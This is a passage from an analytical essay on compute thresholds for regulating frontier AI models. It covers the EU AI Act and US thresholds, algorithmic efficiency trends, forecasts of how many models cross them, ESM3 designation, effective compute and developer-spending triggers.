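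Suppose the largest run has just reached the threshold, M is 10 and g is 3. The largest run grows fivefold a year while the danger point falls threefold, so the gap between them shrinks by a factor of 15 a year. They meet after log 10 / log 15 = 0.85 years, or about ten months, at roughly four times the threshold. The danger point falls to the threshold itself after 25 months. In the roughly 15 months between those two dates, anyone who trains a dangerous model has to cross the threshold. This period lasts only five months at g = 10 and two months at g = 60.

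Mertens and colleagues studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Training compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the top models. This result is less certain than it looks, because it depends on outside guesses about models such as GPT-4.5, whose compute OpenAI has not published. But among major developers' models, the least compute that achieved a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold over the period.

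The time between a capability's first appearance and its spread is useful only if governments act during it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that new capabilities will become "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year", because open models that run on a personal computer are close behind the leading models. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that lowering the threshold would not help indefinitely. As the compute needed to train a model with a given capability falls, small clusters that no government monitors become sufficient, and eventually a single consumer chip might be.

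The argument also assumes that the largest training runs produce the most capable models, which was often untrue between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so these models used less than about 6 × 10^25. The EU threshold covered those that used at least half of GPT-4's compute, while the American threshold was too high to cover any of them.

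### Whether the thresholds gave early warning in 2025

In 2025, leading developers began to treat their models as possible aids to making biological weapons. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent. Neither company had proof that its model was that dangerous.

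Neither company has published the training compute of these models. If they resembled most leading models of the time, training them took between 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP. In that case, the EU's margin for this danger, measured with 2025 methods, was at most 6, and the American margin was at most 0.6. Both could have been smaller, since another developer might have reached the same ability with less compute.

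On that assumption, the EU's threshold was early, because GPT-4 had passed 10^25 in March 2023, more than two years before either release. But the law's duties for models with systemic risk only began to apply on 2 August 2025, after both releases. The American threshold would not have covered either model, and Trump had already revoked the order in January 2025.

### Whether AI is speeding up the decline

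If AI systems help find better training methods, g could rise. AI already appears to be speeding up work at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. But more code does not necessarily mean more efficient training.

A regulator could not work out g from a faster pace of capability gains either, because the pace also depends on compute growth. Suppose that capability rises with the logarithm of compute multiplied by efficiency. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold (g = 3), that product grows 15-fold a year. To double the pace of capability gains, it would have to grow 225-fold a year (15 × 15). If compute growth stayed at fivefold, g would have to be 45, and a tenfold margin would last about seven months.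 If compute growth also rose to 15-fold, g would have to be 15, and the margin would last about ten months.

How much automated researchers could raise g depends partly on where the gains come from. Patel and Han report a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training data are the kind automated researchers could find by trial and error, which would make a rapid rise more likely. The Transformer experiments suggest a slower rise. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues warn that a method whose benefits grow with scale can look unremarkable in a small test, so even a very large number of automated researchers might need large training runs to discover it.

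## Whether the thresholds should move up, move down or be supplemented

To keep a compute threshold tied to the same level of capability, a regulator has to lower it as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2024 should have fallen to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP by 2026. If the regulator instead wants the threshold to keep pace with the largest training runs, which grow about fivefold a year, it should have risen to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 225 times the lower figure.

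### Reasons to lower and reasons to raise

In their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla give algorithmic efficiency as the reason to lower a threshold. The reasons to raise one are that society adapts, partly because newer AI models help defend against older ones, and that regulators can examine only a limited number of models. A threshold may also prove too low if evaluations keep finding that the models above it are harmless.

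Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold as technology develops, but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, points out that the article names both algorithmic and hardware efficiency. The first is a reason to lower the threshold and the second is a reason to raise it.

Cheaper chips let more developers afford a training run of 10^25 operations, but unlike better algorithms, they don't make the resulting model more capable. If the price of computation keeps halving every 2.1 years, a run that cost $7 million in 2024 will cost about $1 million in 2030. With the same methods and data, it will produce the same model, with the same risks and the same screening margin. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* lists the automatic exemption of smaller developers as one advantage of a compute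 threshold, and cheaper hardware gradually removes that exemption. Raising the threshold would restore it, but would also exempt models that are just as risky as they are now, even though more people could afford to train them.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written in autumn 2024, that compute thresholds are unsuitable for any lasting regulation. Ball's reasoning was that falling prices force the threshold up, and a higher threshold then misses small models that have caught up with large ones. Within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. Ball also expected developers to spread training runs over many data centres. The total number of operations would stay the same, but outsiders would find it harder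 to check because each cloud company would see only part of the run. Ball still accepted compute thresholds as a temporary way to get the four largest developers talking to the government.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published around the same time in the newsletter Transformer, defends compute as an initial filter for dangers that no model poses yet, because these will probably appear first in the largest models. It argues that testing every new model instead would ruin start-ups, and that measures such as user numbers become available only after release. It also argues that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government to hide the training run.

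The two articles are closer than their titles suggest. In both, compute is an acceptable way to find the next few leading models. The defence explicitly does not cover what should happen once dangerous abilities spread to smaller models, which is Ball's main worry.

### How many models cross the thresholds

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models, released or announced up to mid-2025, that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It puts only two above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26). A further 22 models may be above 10^25. Where developers publish too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Gemini 1.5 Pro, at an inferred 1.6 × 10^25, could therefore easily be under the EU threshold of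 10^25.

The number of models above the thresholds should grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. It estimates the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then assumes that other models will be distributed below it as they have been in the past. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment stalls and only a few developers stay near the front, and rises to 528 if investment booms and spreads.

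Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from the world's total AI computation, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 30–40% of it to training models for release and divide that share among large and small models in the same proportions as developers did from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (90% interval 45 to 148). Epoch AI's median forecast roughly doubles each year, which implies about 120 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028, within Kumar and Manning's range.

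Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which omits many smaller ones and included only 156 of at least 324 models thought to be above 10^23. Epoch AI also counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 share an entry. But the forecasts may also include models that the EU rules won't cover, because some will never reach the EU market and some video generators may not qualify as general-purpose. Erben and colleagues separately projected the number of models above 10^25 for dates up to August 2026, with an uncertainty range of 25 to 2,007 models.

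Even the middle of these ranges would strain the Commission's evaluation unit, which had 36 staff according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). At Kumar and Manning's median for 2028, each staff member would have four or five models to oversee, although some of those models will have been retired by then.

### The proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10^26

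Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP because they think 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They would set the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review it twice a year, based on how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much efficiency has risen. The compute used in the largest training runs doubles about every six months, so each review would have to allow for that growth. They state that these views are their own and not the Commission's.

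The proposal changes the screen's purpose. A threshold tied to a danger level should cover a model for as long as it is dangerous, but one aimed at the top 20 drops a model once enough larger ones exist, even if its abilities and the world's defences have not changed. Erben and colleagues accept this. They expect abilities to spread to smaller models and want other legal tools to deal with that. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, since doing so would bring in many old models.

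Raising the threshold tenfold also divides the screening margin by ten. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP might have missed Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with stricter safeguards against biological weapons. Epoch AI thinks training the model probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than most leading models of the time. The present EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is below that whole range, while 10^26 falls in the middle of it.

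The Transformer article proposes letting regulators raise a threshold after tests find nothing dangerous in the models above it. That condition is hard to meet when Anthropic and OpenAI say they cannot rule out a serious danger in their own models. The argument that regulators have limited staff is stronger, but it supports raising the threshold only for the duties that take up their time. The EU AI Act currently uses the same threshold for notification and evaluations. Notification takes regulators little time, so the EU could keep that duty at 10^25 FLOP and require evaluations only above a higher threshold.

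Erben and colleagues also assume that training compute is growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, though they admit that the measurements are poor. If Ho's best guess is right and efficiency improves tenfold each year, the assumption is wrong, and the 20 models trained with the most compute may not be the 20 most capable.

### What the Commission has done

The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption.

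The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). In September 2026, the copy of Article 51 on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave 10^25 as the threshold.

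### Other ways to choose models

| Approach | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold tenfold below the largest run | Models trained on nearly the largest scale | Efficient smaller models, and older models that are still dangerous |
| Amendments under Article 51(3) | Whatever range the Commission chooses | Models that become dangerous between amendments |
| Designation under Article 51(1)(b) | Individual capable models below the threshold | Models the Commission doesn't know about or that are too specialised |
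| Capability tests | Abilities that testers can demonstrate, at any amount of compute | Dangers during training, and abilities the tests fail to bring out |
| Effective compute | Models trained with unusually efficient methods | Models whose efficiency the regulator underestimates |
| Developer's spending | All the models and internal work of the richest companies | Small developers with efficient methods |

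A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run would keep the regulator's workload fairly steady. Kumar and Manning expect it to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. But one company's decision could change every other company's duties. Before xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the largest run with a numerical estimate on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25. Grok-3 would have raised the threshold from 5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models at the time, would have fallen below it. Erben and colleagues warn that companies might also time their disclosures to move the threshold. Basing the threshold on the trend in large runs instead of the single largest run would reduce both problems.

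### Designating models below the threshold

Under Article 51(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, the Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The EU can therefore add models that the compute threshold misses, which it could not do with a simple compute threshold alone.

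The biology model ESM3 shows the limits of that power. It predicts and designs proteins, working with their amino-acid sequences, three-dimensional shapes and biological functions. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They relied on the model's documentation and ran no experiments, and other researchers doubt that current biology tools add much real-world risk.

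The Commission can designate only general-purpose models as posing systemic risk, and its guidelines associate "general-purpose" with generating human language, or images or video from text. ESM3 does neither. Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to read the term more broadly, designate ESM3 and then revise the guidelines. They cite a recital of the Act that treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, as general. The Act's criteria for designation also mention biological sequences as a type of input. Parliament and the member states could instead amend the Act to cover specialised models, but that would take much longer than reinterpreting the term.

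Qureshi and colleagues give a training compute of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download. That looks like a mistake, because 6 × parameters × tokens gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP with the 771 billion tokens they cite. The figure fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, much better. The downloadable version is therefore probably below even the 10^23 FLOP that the guidelines use to identify general-purpose models. It would also have been below the Executive Order's separate threshold for biology models, which the largest version exceeded. Designation would come late for the small version anyway, because people who have already downloaded it can keep using it.

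### Measuring capability or efficiency

Testing for dangerous abilities addresses the risk more directly than counting operations, and Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by capability. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Some dangers may also arise during training, before anyone can test the finished model.

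Ordinary benchmarks could serve as a second filter at much lower cost. Some versions of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, also covered models about as capable as those at the compute threshold. The Transformer article calls such a clause "a bit of a fudge", but it would cover a model like DeepSeek-V3, which outperformed a larger model above the EU threshold. Developers could train a model to score badly on a known benchmark, but they might lose customers, who also use those scores to choose between products.

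Effective compute adjusts the operation count for better methods:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference year

If a model takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and its methods are ten times as efficient as those of the reference year, its effective compute is 3 × 10^25. A fixed threshold in effective compute is the same as a threshold in ordinary compute that falls as methods improve, so it would preserve the screening margin. But the efficiency multiplier is very uncertain. Published yearly estimates run from about 1.6 to 57, so after two years the adjustment could be from 2.5-fold to more than 3,000-fold. Developers know their own efficiency best, but they would have a reason to understate it. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators pay for their own experiments, in which researchers remove one technique at a time to measure its effect, but such experiments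 are prohibitively expensive at the scale of the leading models.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of using the model as the trigger. Their sample law covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI. They argue that the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models, so lawmakers would have to update the trigger less often.

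A law triggered by a company's spending could also reach dangers that no single model's operation count captures. A company might let a rival state steal a powerful training method, or run hundreds of small models together as one system. It might also use a model covered by a compute threshold to invent a more efficient design, then train a successor below the threshold. A compute rule would have to specify whether that successor counts, whereas a spending trigger would cover the company regardless.

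The Transformer article's objections to other measures largely don't apply to this proposed spending trigger, because it spares start-ups and a company knows its budget before it trains a model. The revenue tests in the California and New York laws, by contrast, only narrow the group that the compute threshold has selected. According to Maldonado, Illinois's SB 315 and a draft federal bill use matching definitions.

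A spending trigger can miss a small developer that needs little money to build a capable model. A law could cover any developer that either spends $1 billion or trains a model above a compute threshold, but a small company that distils a capable model could still avoid both tests. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the legislature removed that provision in March 2026.
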